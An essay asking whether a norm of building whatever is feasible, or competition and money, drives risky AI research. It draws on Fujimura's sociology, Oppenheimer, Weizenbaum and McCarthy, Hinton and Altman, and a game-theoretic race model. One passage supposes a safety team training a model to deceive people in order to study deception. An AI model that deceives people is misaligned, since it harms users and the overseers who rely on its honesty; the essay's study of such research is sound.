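# Does a norm of building whatever is feasible drive risky AI research?

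## What "do-ability" means in research

Artificial intelligence (AI) research consists largely of building things. To find out whether a program can write software or design a molecule, researchers usually have to build the program and try it, and other people can then use it. Critics of AI, and of technical research communities more generally, say that researchers ask whether they can build something but seldom whether they should. The critics attribute this habit to a shared expectation, here called the do-ability norm, that being able to build something interesting is reason enough to build it.

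The charge that a norm of building whatever is feasible drives research matters most for risky AI research, which raises the chance of large-scale harm by extending dangerous abilities, making misuse easier or deploying poorly understood systems. Some people who worry about such research don't blame a norm, because they think competition between developers, and the money behind it, would produce the same research whatever the researchers believed. Others who worry about it think building first is the right way to proceed.

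The word "do-able" also has an older meaning in the sociology of science, where it describes how scientists manage to get research done. This meaning implies nothing about what anyone ought to build. People can easily confuse the two senses and treat evidence for the sociological idea as evidence for the norm.

### Do-able problems in cancer research

The sociologist Joan Fujimura set out the idea in 1987, in a study of basic cancer research that included a case from a biotechnology company. For her, a problem is do-able when scientists can align their tasks at three levels of work. The experiment is a set of tasks at the bench. The laboratory is where people carry out experiments, with its staff, equipment and budget. The social world is the wider setting of funders, employers, journals, suppliers and fellow researchers. Articulation is the planning and coordination that aligns the levels,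 such as persuading a funding agency, buying supplies, hiring someone with the right skill or finding an audience for the result. The term "articulation" comes from the sociology of work. Anselm Strauss's *The Articulation of Project Work* offered a general model of how people fit the pieces of a project together.

Technical feasibility is only one part of do-ability. Sorgner's study of doctoral students in particle physics, *Constructing ‘Doable’ Dissertations in Collaborative Research*, retells a case from Fujimura's fieldwork. A PhD student was a year from graduating when another group published a solution to the student's problem. The experiments were still feasible, but a dissertation has to be original. Hiring committees might also have seen a late graduation as a personal failure, so the student finished the dissertation on a secondary problem.

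Some problems become do-able for many laboratories at once. Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, published a year after the first study, traced how research on oncogenes (cancer genes that develop from normal genes in the cell) spread across American cancer research. Funding from the US National Institutes of Health grew from 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 to 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Proponents of the oncogene theory had packaged their ideas with standard laboratory techniques. They posed questions that other scientists could investigate with those techniques, in laboratories that already had the equipment or could get it cheaply, for audiences that wanted the answers. The techniques had also become easy to learn. One student with no experience of DNA sequencing worked out about 1,000 bases of a gene in seven months. Fujimura judged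 that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because others had joined.

Time pressure had the same effect, since a scientist who needed five years to produce a result could no longer expect to win grants. This is a close study of one field, so it provides little evidence of how common such bandwagons are. But it does show that work can pile up where tools, money and audiences make it easy, without anyone needing to believe that feasible experiments ought to be done.

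Scientists also judge whether a problem is interesting, separately from whether they can do it. Rushforth, Franssen and de Rijcke (2018), in *Portfolios of Worth*, studied how the leaders of two Dutch biomedical groups handled both judgments under evaluation systems that favoured well-cited papers in prestigious journals. Researchers may value ambitious, unconventional work, but it does little for their careers unless it also leads to such papers. So a problem can be interesting and do-able and still go unstudied. A problem can also be both without anyone having considered whether the result would make society better off.

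### The same idea in machine learning

In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) applied Fujimura's framework to computer scientists who try to measure and reduce discrimination by algorithms. They interviewed ten senior researchers in Europe, most of them collaborators in one EU-funded project. They wanted to know why such researchers keep mainly to mathematical methods when critics, and several of the interviewees, want more work with social scientists and the people the algorithms affect.

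Fairness research was once hard to do at all. Before about 2015, the computer science community cared about scale and efficiency, and early fairness researchers struggled to persuade colleagues that their subject counted. Datasets and metrics changed that, because researchers could now show colleagues a biased dataset and reduce fairness to a number that other researchers could compare and companies could ask for. But as Fahimi and colleagues point out, this also tempted people to think that only what the metric captures is unfair.

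Socially oriented work fitted much less well. Projects ran for three to five years, and one interviewee said they typically ended before a real user tried the software. A bank's budget stopped a plan for several credit-scoring models. One professor had doctoral students do few-day ethnographic studies without formal training, and another researcher used colleagues as stand-ins for intended users. Fahimi and colleagues call such adjustments "tinkering" because they keep research going when the levels do not quite fit.

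Ten interviews is a small sample, and people tidy up their own histories when they tell them. Attitudes also played some part. One professor held that the laboratory should deal with computational and statistical questions and leave political ones alone. Still, the interviewees worked in a subfield that exists because of social harm, and several wanted to engage with that harm more broadly, but funding, staffing and publishing kept getting in the way. If that happens in fairness research, a lack of attention to consequences elsewhere in machine learning is weak evidence that researchers think consequences don't matter.

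### An invented example: training a larger model

An example closer to the worries about AI is a university group deciding whether to train a larger language model, a program that learns to predict text. The group's current model has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 140 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The new model would be ten times larger and learn from ten times as much text.

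At the level of the experiment, the tasks are to gather and clean the text, adapt the training code, run it and test the result. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The new run therefore needs

6 × (70 billion) × (1.4 trillion) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations,

a hundred times as many as the old one. The group has done each task before on a smaller scale and expects no great trouble.

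The plan fails at the level of the laboratory. The group owns 64 chips, each of which sustains 400 trillion operations a second, so the run would take about 266 days. The only engineer who can keep it going has a six-month contract. The group could finish in 17 days by renting 1,000 chips of the same kind, but that would cost roughly $820,000 at $2 per chip per hour.

None of the group's grants will cover the bill, so the problem moves into the social world. A company offers to pay if the model is ready before a major conference and does well on the public benchmarks, the shared tests the field uses to compare models. The group's leader takes the engineer off another project, cuts the testing plan to fit the rental period and arranges everything around the sponsor's deadline. This work of fitting the pieces together is called articulation, and when it succeeds, the larger model is a do-able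 problem.

Nobody in the story discussed whether the model should exist. They might all have been willing to, but the question never arose because no task, budget line or audience required an answer. If the sponsor had also demanded evidence that the model would not help a novice make a weapon, testing for this would have become part of the work, and the project would have stalled if nobody in the group could run the test. Outsiders can therefore change which problems are do-able by insisting on caution, just as they can by insisting on speed.

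### "Can" implies "ought"

A maxim usually traced to Immanuel Kant holds that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Hasan Ozbekhan reversed the maxim in the subtitle of *The Triumph of Technology*, an essay that the System Development Corporation published in 1967. In the reversed form, "can" implies "ought", so being technically able to do something becomes a reason, or even an obligation, to do it. This is one common meaning of "technological imperative", and the do-ability norm is a version of it for researchers. Ozbekhan was concerned with planning, and the essay proposes settling the norms first and then assessing what is feasible in their light.

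Discussions of the imperative also draw on the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote about "technique". *The Sociology of Technique* explains this as the rational methodology for reaching an organisation's goals as efficiently as possible. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul held that technique had become autonomous and developed by its own internal necessities. In a passage quoted in *Coming to Grips with Ellul* (2006), he says that researchers must either let others apply their findings or break off their research. His example is the atomic physicists, who had to accept the state's conditions because they saw that only the laboratories at Los Alamos, where the United States developed the atomic bomb, had the instruments they needed to go on.

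But the physicists in this example need not have believed that they ought to build whatever they could. They needed equipment, and the state controlled it. In Fujimura's terms, the laboratory and the social world had fixed which problems were do-able. The passage better supports a claim about dependence on funders than one about a norm.

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) uses "technological imperative" in another sense, to mean that a technology works only if people rebuild its surroundings to suit it. A society that adopts the car has to supply roads, fuel and repair shops. This kind of imperative explains why one decision to build leads to many others, but not why people make the first one. Winner comes close to the critics' charge when he remarks in passing, without survey evidence, that people who work on computing capacity are seldom interested in the full range of possible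 applications.

Fujimura's account gives a condition that research has to meet before it gets done. If scientists have solved a problem, they managed to align the levels. The imperative runs the other way, from being able to do a thing to doing it, and adds that this is how things should be, so her account does not imply it. Nor did her cancer researchers follow such a rule. They did not readily abandon a successful programme for a new opportunity, and they changed course when the gains outweighed the drawbacks or when their existing work was stuck. In the slogan, "can" also means only technical ability, whereas a do-able problem already has funding, staff and a willing audience. An experiment that the law forbids and no funder will support may be technically easy and still not be do-able. In *Crafting Science*, a later book on the same research, Fujimura was still asking how scientists create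 "good" problems, which is a question about how science works.

The two ideas can still affect each other. If reviewers and funders hold the do-ability norm, they will reward people for building whatever is newly feasible, which makes such work more do-able in Fujimura's sense. An observer who sees only the finished systems cannot tell whether they resulted from a norm or from cheap tools and eager sponsors.

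### What the charge against AI research says

AI and biotechnology are examples of technoscience, research in which finding things out and making things are one activity. According to an account that Fujimura quotes, the molecular biologists who recombined the DNA of two species in 1973 saw both a way to study genes and a prospect of industrial products. Unlike an astronomer who discovers a comet, the group that finds out what a 70-billion-parameter model can do has created what it is studying, so it often cannot follow the advice to "study it first and decide later whether to build it."

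Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, rather than to make them safer. It overlaps with risky AI research but is not the same thing. Building a better model for forecasting rain is capabilities research, and it threatens hardly anyone. A safety team that trains a model to deceive people, in order to study deception, is doing research that could be risky if the model got out.

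People make the charge in three strengths, which need different evidence. The weakest version is that the do-ability norm exists in AI. What researchers build will not establish this, because the group in the example would behave the same way if it cared only about the sponsor's money. A critic has to show that researchers accept "it's interesting and we can do it" as a sufficient reason, and expect their colleagues to accept it. Interviews can help. Nathan and Hyams, for instance, drew from theirs the term "engineering mindset", for an overriding interest in understanding and building things that crowds out interest in policy and consequences. But that is a mindset rather than a norm, since a field full of people who have it could still expect them to justify what they build.

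A stronger version of the claim holds that the norm adds risk. It compares the field as it is with the same field, with the same money and rivals, in which people expected a reason beyond feasibility before they built. If the university group had expected such a reason, it might have turned the sponsor down or insisted on a full set of misuse tests before releasing the model, in which case the norm made a difference. The difference was very small if the sponsor would then have taken its $820,000 to another group, which would have trained the same model on the same schedule.

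The strongest version makes the norm the main cause of risk from AI research, ahead of competition and money. Someone could accept the two weaker claims, that researchers have the norm and that it makes some projects more dangerous, but reject this one because they think rivalry between companies causes most of the risk. Competing companies need researchers who are willing to build large models, and those researchers need someone to pay for the chips. When a project depends on both the norm and commercial pressure, there is no obvious way to say which is the main cause. We can still ask which would be easier to change, and how much risky research would continue afterwards.

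## The view that a habit of building what is feasible makes AI research riskier

Much of the case that a norm of building whatever is feasible adds risk comes from scientists who described the habit in themselves or their colleagues. Several had helped build weapons, and people still quote them in arguments about AI.

### Oppenheimer and the "technically sweet"

The best-known description of this habit comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on his case and then revoked his security clearance. FAS's *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* treats this as a watershed in American nuclear policy. One allegation was that he had kept people from working on the hydrogen bomb. In the transcript, which Polenberg (2002) edited as *In the Matter of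 J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he told the board that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, and he didn't think anybody had opposed making it.

Oppenheimer was explaining why his advice on the hydrogen bomb might have been different later. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the advisory committee he chaired recommended against an all-out programme to build one, although its members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success. Oppenheimer testified that they "did not like the weapon", and two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote that it was wrong on fundamental ethical principles to start developing it. By early 1951 physicists had a much better idea of how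 to make it work. Oppenheimer could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone in 1949 if it had known then what it knew by 1951. He said the committee never mentioned the moral and political issues again in its later advice on the bomb.

Critics of the norm can read this as a confession that an elegant design, which has no bearing on morality, softened the committee's moral objection. But the record supports other explanations too. President Truman had ordered the work to continue in January 1950, so the committee was by then advising on how to carry out someone else's decision. Oppenheimer also said that if the committee had had the technical knowledge he gained later, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the bomb from the enemy. A design that comes easily to one side will probably come easily to the other, so a "sweet" solution is also evidence of what rivals can do.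 And he was defending himself against the charge of obstruction, which gave him a reason to present building as the natural thing to do. He doubted that all his colleagues would agree with him.

His memories of 1945 are more useful to the critics, because he had less reason to shape them. He recalled that people at Los Alamos never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered, although fear of a German bomb had started the project. They wanted the weapon ready before the war ended, in case the country needed it. He heard very little talk at Los Alamos about whether to use it, and thought the "hotbed" of that discussion was Chicago, where other project scientists worked. Both groups served the same government in the same war, so the difference suggests that local habits and circumstances mattered. For example, the Chicago scientists had more time because they had finished most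 of their share of the work.

### Wiener, von Neumann and Joy

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed that a scientist could act differently. A researcher at an aircraft company had asked him for a paper he wrote during the war, to use in a guided missile project. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly* (Wiener, 1947). Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but after Hiroshima and Nagasaki he considered this "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that the atomic scientists had given unlimited power to the people they trusted least. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

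Wiener objected to a habit of sharing more than to a habit of building. In AI the two are close, since a group that publishes a trained model gives others the model itself and not only a description of it. He also conceded that his refusal was a symbolic protest, because the company could get the paper from the government. He didn't favor secrecy in general, but he wanted a say in what to withhold. He thought that wartime restrictions on scientists talking to one another would, if they continued, make scientists totally irresponsible.

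John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and later sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, stated the critics' principle in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune*. Discussing the possibility of controlling the climate, he wrote: "What could be done, of course, is no index to what should be done".

Yet von Neumann expected people to exploit such things once they became possible, and he rejected bans as a "pseudosolution". He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate them for long, and that even military secrecy worked for only perhaps five years. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, because anyone who broke it could gain a military advantage. Most importantly, in his view, prohibition is "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". He hoped instead for an end to war or, failing that,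 a long series of small, correct decisions.

Von Neumann's remark about ethos is good evidence for the critics, since he was describing the norm without campaigning against it. But if the whole of industrial society shares the ethos, changing the habits of AI laboratories won't achieve much while governments and customers still want whatever the laboratories can make.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired*, Joy (2000) applied the argument to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Bill Joy was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, and so was criticising his own profession. He thought scientists and engineers often fail to see the consequences of their inventions while they are excited by discovery. He had learned from the atomic scientists' experience that a project can gain momentum that nobody chose, and he wanted people to think more before they built. Nuclear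 weapons need rare materials and large installations, but Joy feared that the new technologies would need little more than knowledge. In that case, governments would have few places to intervene, and the restraint of the people with the knowledge would matter more.

Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up some lines of research. Max More replied within weeks, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), that this was unrealistic and that Joy had ignored people who had studied the problem for years. More's complaint is about the remedy, so even if he is right, Joy could still be right that his colleagues think about consequences too late. Joy's point about materials only partly fits AI, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips, while running a published model takes far fewer.

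### Weizenbaum on compulsive programmers and forbidden tasks

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the fullest case about computing. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed that users and some psychiatrists took it seriously. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) describes people who build for the sake of building and argues that some things should not be built.

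In the chapter *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, Weizenbaum (1976) describes young men who work at the computer for twenty or thirty hours at a time, have food brought to them and sleep on cots nearby. Other hard-working programmers write programs to solve problems, but these compulsive programmers see a problem mainly as an opportunity to interact with the machine. They favour vast projects with vague goals, such as a system that could learn any board game, and can go on believing that these require no knowledge except of computers. According to Weizenbaum, they often abandon a project at exactly the point where they would have to stop programming and learn something outside computing.

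That last observation is relevant to the do-ability norm because it describes a way of choosing problems that filters out questions about the world, including questions about harm, without anyone deciding to ignore them. Weizenbaum attributes the attraction of programming to power. The programmer makes the laws of a small universe that he controls completely, and each success makes him want to prove his control again. In an earlier version of the argument, Weizenbaum (1975) connected this need for certainty and control with science, philosophy and religion.

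The portrait is weak evidence. Weizenbaum does not say how many such people there are, and his compulsive programmers leave their systems undocumented and often unfinished, so they are unlikely to produce a dangerous technology. The careful professionals, whom he admires, are better at building things that work, but the problem they want to solve may be one that nobody should solve, or its solution may have bad effects elsewhere.

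Weizenbaum's other argument does apply to professionals. *A Computer and Its Man*, RAND's review of the book, summarizes its purpose as arguing that computers ought not to engage in some activities and that people ought not to do some kinds of research. This argument does not depend on what computers can do. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed out that he had seen no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might in principle reach. But he thought a computer's experience of the world would always differ from a person's, which would leave it alien to some human concerns.

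His main example was psychotherapy by computer. He held that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. Surgeons need some distance from the patient to cut, but they should remember that the patient is a person, and nobody should lead patients to see themselves as objects. He believed that therapy by machine would necessarily lead patients to see themselves that way. In his view, a program that removed the symptoms would therefore not have fully cured the patient, and its use would damage how people in general think of themselves.

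Weizenbaum objected to research on speech recognition for a different reason, its likely uses. He believed the project's military sponsor saw the work as a long step towards an automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use the technology for surveillance. In 1975 the *New York Times* had reported that the US National Security Agency intercepted nearly all cable and telex messages leaving the country and sorted them by computer. Weizenbaum inferred that the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet understand speech. Forty years later the *Intercept* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency was turning recorded speech into searchable text. He had foreseen this harmful use decades before the technology worked well. But the same technology now provides captions for deaf people and dictation for those who can't type, so his prediction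 does not settle whether the research was a mistake.

### McCarthy's attack on the book

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and led Stanford University's AI laboratory, was the book's most hostile reviewer. In a draft he circulated in March 1976, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum was using computer science to support the idea that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong, and that the book made extreme statements and later contradicted them. Weizenbaum answered in April, and McCarthy responded two days later with *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976).

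Weizenbaum won several of the exchanges about what he had written. McCarthy had attributed to him the view that computers could not be made to reason as powerfully as people, but a passage in the book contradicts that view. McCarthy agreed to drop a sentence linking the book's rhetoric to the "new left", though he continued to defend the Defense Department. He also admitted a misstatement about science as the main source of knowledge, and accepted that Weizenbaum was not claiming to judge other people's characters. By September, however, Weizenbaum (1976) had told a colleague that McCarthy seemed unwilling to change the review, whereas the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had revised his own, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments.

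McCarthy's criticism was stronger on how anyone would apply the book's principles. Weizenbaum had called some research "obscene", and McCarthy asked for a definition that would let a graduate student know how to avoid the offence. He also asked why one group's work on language was acceptable and another's was not, and he asked Weizenbaum to name a compulsive programmer or two, or at least to say how many worked in MIT's laboratories. These are fair questions for anyone who wants a norm to replace "build what you can", because researchers can't follow a rule they can't interpret, and a vague rule gives power to whoever interprets it. McCarthy suspected that the movement for technology assessment wanted this kind of power to approve science. Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years after its German edition appeared, shared McCarthy's complaint that it was contradictory and also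 found it sweeping.

Neither Weizenbaum nor McCarthy proved his case on whether a computer could understand people. McCarthy's counterexample was people who are both deaf and blind. Their experience differs greatly from other people's, yet they come to see the world in surprisingly similar ways. But they have human bodies and grow up among other people, and Weizenbaum's argument was about machines without that upbringing.

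McCarthy thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature until scientists understood mental processes better, so he was not a spokesman for the do-ability norm. When he proposed a debate on whether such a program was immoral, he assumed that its makers would test it for effectiveness and side effects, as doctors test treatments. He was willing to ask whether a program would hurt its users, but he resisted the idea that it could be wrong even if it helped them. Buchanan (1976), at the same university, took a milder line in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, and thought that readers who were not alarmed by the book could still use its challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

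### Hinton and Altman

An essay featured in Longreads' *A Certain Danger Lurks There* (2023) says that Weizenbaum was a lonely figure among computer scientists for the last three decades of his life, but would have had more company in 2023. The people it names include Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI.

In 2015 Hinton told Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies risks from advanced AI, that he expected political systems to use the technology to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but in truth the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Raffi Khatchadourian, who reported the conversation in the *New Yorker*, wrote that the reply echoed Oppenheimer. This is better evidence about motives than most, because Hinton could have given more respectable reasons but chose not to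 rely on them.

Hinton left Google in 2023 and told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work. He said he used to answer questions about dangerous research by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's line, but no longer did. He also no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least thirty to fifty years away. A critic of the norm can say that he confronted the consequences only after the technical success, as Oppenheimer had described. Perhaps he had weighed them all along and judged them distant, but the 2015 remark counts against that reading, since he already expected serious misuse and gave curiosity as his reason for carrying on. In 2023 he also consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. If this replaceability argument is true, his curiosity made little difference to the outcome.

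In a 2023 profile in the *New York Times*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible. Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony described scientists who see a sweet problem and go ahead with it. Altman's version leaves out the scientists, which turns a remark about their behavior into a claim that the result is inevitable. Critics worry more about this version because people who believe a technology will arrive whatever they do have no reason to ask whether they should build it. A single remark to a journalist can't show how OpenAI makes decisions, but it does show that Altman thought this an acceptable reason to give in public.

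### Research culture as a form of governance

These are the views of a few famous men, but the claim about risk concerns whole communities. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Lalitha Sundaram (2023) explains why a community's habits could matter as much as its rules. Sundaram argues that discussions of catastrophic risk tend to offer a choice between leaving scientists alone and controlling them from above. Bostrom, for example, has considered whether only worldwide surveillance and a strong global authority could protect a civilisation from a sufficiently destructive invention. Sundaram defines governance more broadly, as how people shape and steer technologies, which includes scientists' training, the conduct their colleagues expect and the projects their supervisors assign. By that definition, even a laboratory with no rules about dangerous work has a form of governance, and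 the do-ability norm is part of it if members expect one another to build whatever they can.

Sundaram's most striking example is do-it-yourself biology, practised outside universities and companies. Her research found that many community laboratories require members to accept a code of ethics, though outsiders often imagine the field as lawless. Some interview applicants or insist that people work in pairs. Members have reason to behave well and to show it, since an accident would damage the whole movement's reputation. Her evidence shows that enthusiasts who love building things can hold a norm of caution. It can't show how much the culture achieves by itself, because these laboratories are also subject to national safety law and the evidence comes partly from interviews with people who want to look responsible.

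Sundaram admits that research culture is very difficult to study and change. She also notes that a doctoral student who cares about the effects of research will usually work on what the supervisor chooses, and that supervisors respond to career pressures, funding and fashion. Part of what she calls culture therefore consists of incentives, which is compatible with the view that money and rivalry are the main causes of risky research.

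### How the habit would produce risk, step by step

Critics who claim that the norm adds risk need to explain how researchers' attitudes lead to dangerous systems, and each step in that explanation should be possible to disprove. Rivalry can produce much of the same behaviour, by making developers take less care than they would like for fear of losing a race. The best evidence would therefore come from researchers with secure jobs and no competitor close behind.

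According to critics, the process begins when researchers choose problems that are interesting and within reach, without considering the likely effects on other people. Weizenbaum's programmers, who gave up when a project demanded outside knowledge, are an extreme case. The critics would be wrong about how researchers choose if grant drafts, meeting minutes and lists of abandoned ideas showed that groups regularly dropped interesting, feasible and fundable projects because of the harm they might do. They would also be wrong if funding alone decided what researchers worked on, so that they left fascinating problems as soon as the grants moved elsewhere.

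On this view, once the work is under way, curiosity crowds out other questions. This implies that researchers pay less attention to consequences as the puzzle gets better, as Oppenheimer suggested they would have done between 1949 and 1951. That is a stronger claim than that researchers are curious, since a person can be absorbed in a puzzle and still worry about where it leads. One test would be to compare researchers on absorbing projects with similar researchers on dull ones. If both groups raised questions about harm equally often, curiosity would not be crowding those questions out. Another test would be to have a colleague make researchers stop and think about misuse. If they were merely distracted, they should then change some of their plans, and if they never do, distraction was not the problem. Nathan and Hyams's interviews on the engineering mindset are relevant to this step of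 the argument.

Status turns a personal taste for building into a norm. Colleagues admire whoever first makes something work, and someone who decides against building has nothing to show them. Sundaram reports that established scientists often seem to have private concerns about catastrophic risks that they are uneasy about voicing, as one would expect if speaking up could hurt their standing. A survey could check this by asking researchers the same questions anonymously and under their own names. Matching answers would suggest that they feel no pressure to stay quiet. Status would also not create this norm if hiring committees and prize juries rewarded a well-argued decision to stop as highly as a working system, or if researchers who built recklessly lost the respect of their peers, as they might in a community biology laboratory.

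Responsibility then passes to somebody else. In 1945 officials asked Oppenheimer and three other scientists to comment on using the atomic bomb. The four gave some views but said that being scientists did not especially qualify them to decide. They may have been right, since a democracy has good reasons to leave such decisions to elected leaders. This becomes dangerous when researchers assume that managers will consider the consequences, managers assume that regulators will, and regulators hear of the system only when it is finished. Following a sample of projects from proposal to completion would show whether this happens. The critics' account would be wrong if most projects had someone who asked whether the work should go ahead, had the authority to stop it, and sometimes did.

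The last step is release. When a system works, its makers publish it or put it into use, because researchers customarily share results and their colleagues expect them to. Wiener broke with that custom by declining to share a paper. Makers of a trained model have less chance to change their minds after release, because they cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Groups would provide evidence against this step if they regularly withheld working systems that looked dangerous, even when this put them at a disadvantage and no law required it. Secrecy that protects a product from competitors would not count. If university groups with nothing to sell were careful about release while companies in close competition were hasty, the pressure to release would be coming from the market rather than from researchers' habits.

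## The view that competition and money are the real drivers

People who blame the market rather than researchers' habits argue that even a laboratory full of cautious people would build dangerous systems, because a developer that waits for better safety measures loses to one that doesn't. This situation is called a race dynamic.

Many people inside AI companies say competition makes it hard for them to slow down. In a July 2026 letter, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They said that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this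 to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each party does better by defecting. The signatories were only about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how this could happen even if every team behaves rationally. In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

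The number *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When *µ* is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skipping them. The number *e* measures enmity. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

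Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. Suppose both begin with complete safety. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, and winning is worth 1 to it, so it gains about 0.01. The cost is a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, or 0.005. The cut pays, and the rival makes the same calculation. They stop cutting at *s* = 0.5, because a success that is only half as likely makes winning worth half as much, and the next small cut would gain them no more than it cost. The general result is

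*s* = *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

The chance of disaster is therefore one half. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both had stayed completely safe, so cutting safety has only halved each team's expected payoff.

Knowing more makes the teams less careful. If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *x*/2 here. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 2/3.

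If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the other team could win by dropping below 0.1, and it would do so because it prefers a small chance of success to none. The leader has to go down to 0.3, the size of its lead, before the other team can no longer overtake it by cutting safety. The chance of disaster is then 70%, and it would be 90% if the capabilities were 0.8 and 0.7.

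For *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high, because a larger field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. Raising *µ* also lowers the risk. For two hostile teams that know only their own capability, doubling *µ* from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 67% to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested merging teams, building trust between them and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

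The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real companies. The model also assumes that all safety work slows development and that customers never punish recklessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) relaxes the second assumption by giving unsafe developers some chance of being found out and earning nothing. The model also has a single finish line, whereas real companies release similar systems within months of one another, and a runner-up can still cause an accident.

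The result about information is especially fragile. The literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. That is plausible, because a company that can't see its rival's work can't tell whether the rival has slowed down.

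The model's most important assumption for the argument about norms is that every team takes part. The teams decide how carefully to build but not whether to build, and critics of the do-ability norm want researchers to think about that second decision. So the model shows that competition can make teams less careful once they are in a race, but it can't explain why they entered.

### What a leading developer earns and owes

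Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, a report on the amended filing of November 2, the company's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. Over the same period, it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Its third-quarter net loss was $23.29 billion, but this is a poor guide to the business's performance because most of the net loss for the first nine months came from accounting changes in the value of convertible notes (debts that can turn into shares) and similar liabilities.

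Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70 billion of it is due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO concerns*. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could cover the coming year, but to pay the rest it must grow a great deal or keep finding investors.

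Anthropic said in its IPO prospectus that new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In the same prospectus, it warned investors that the technology could pose existential risks. Anthropic had separately disclosed that safety work received roughly 6% of its research computing during one week in July.

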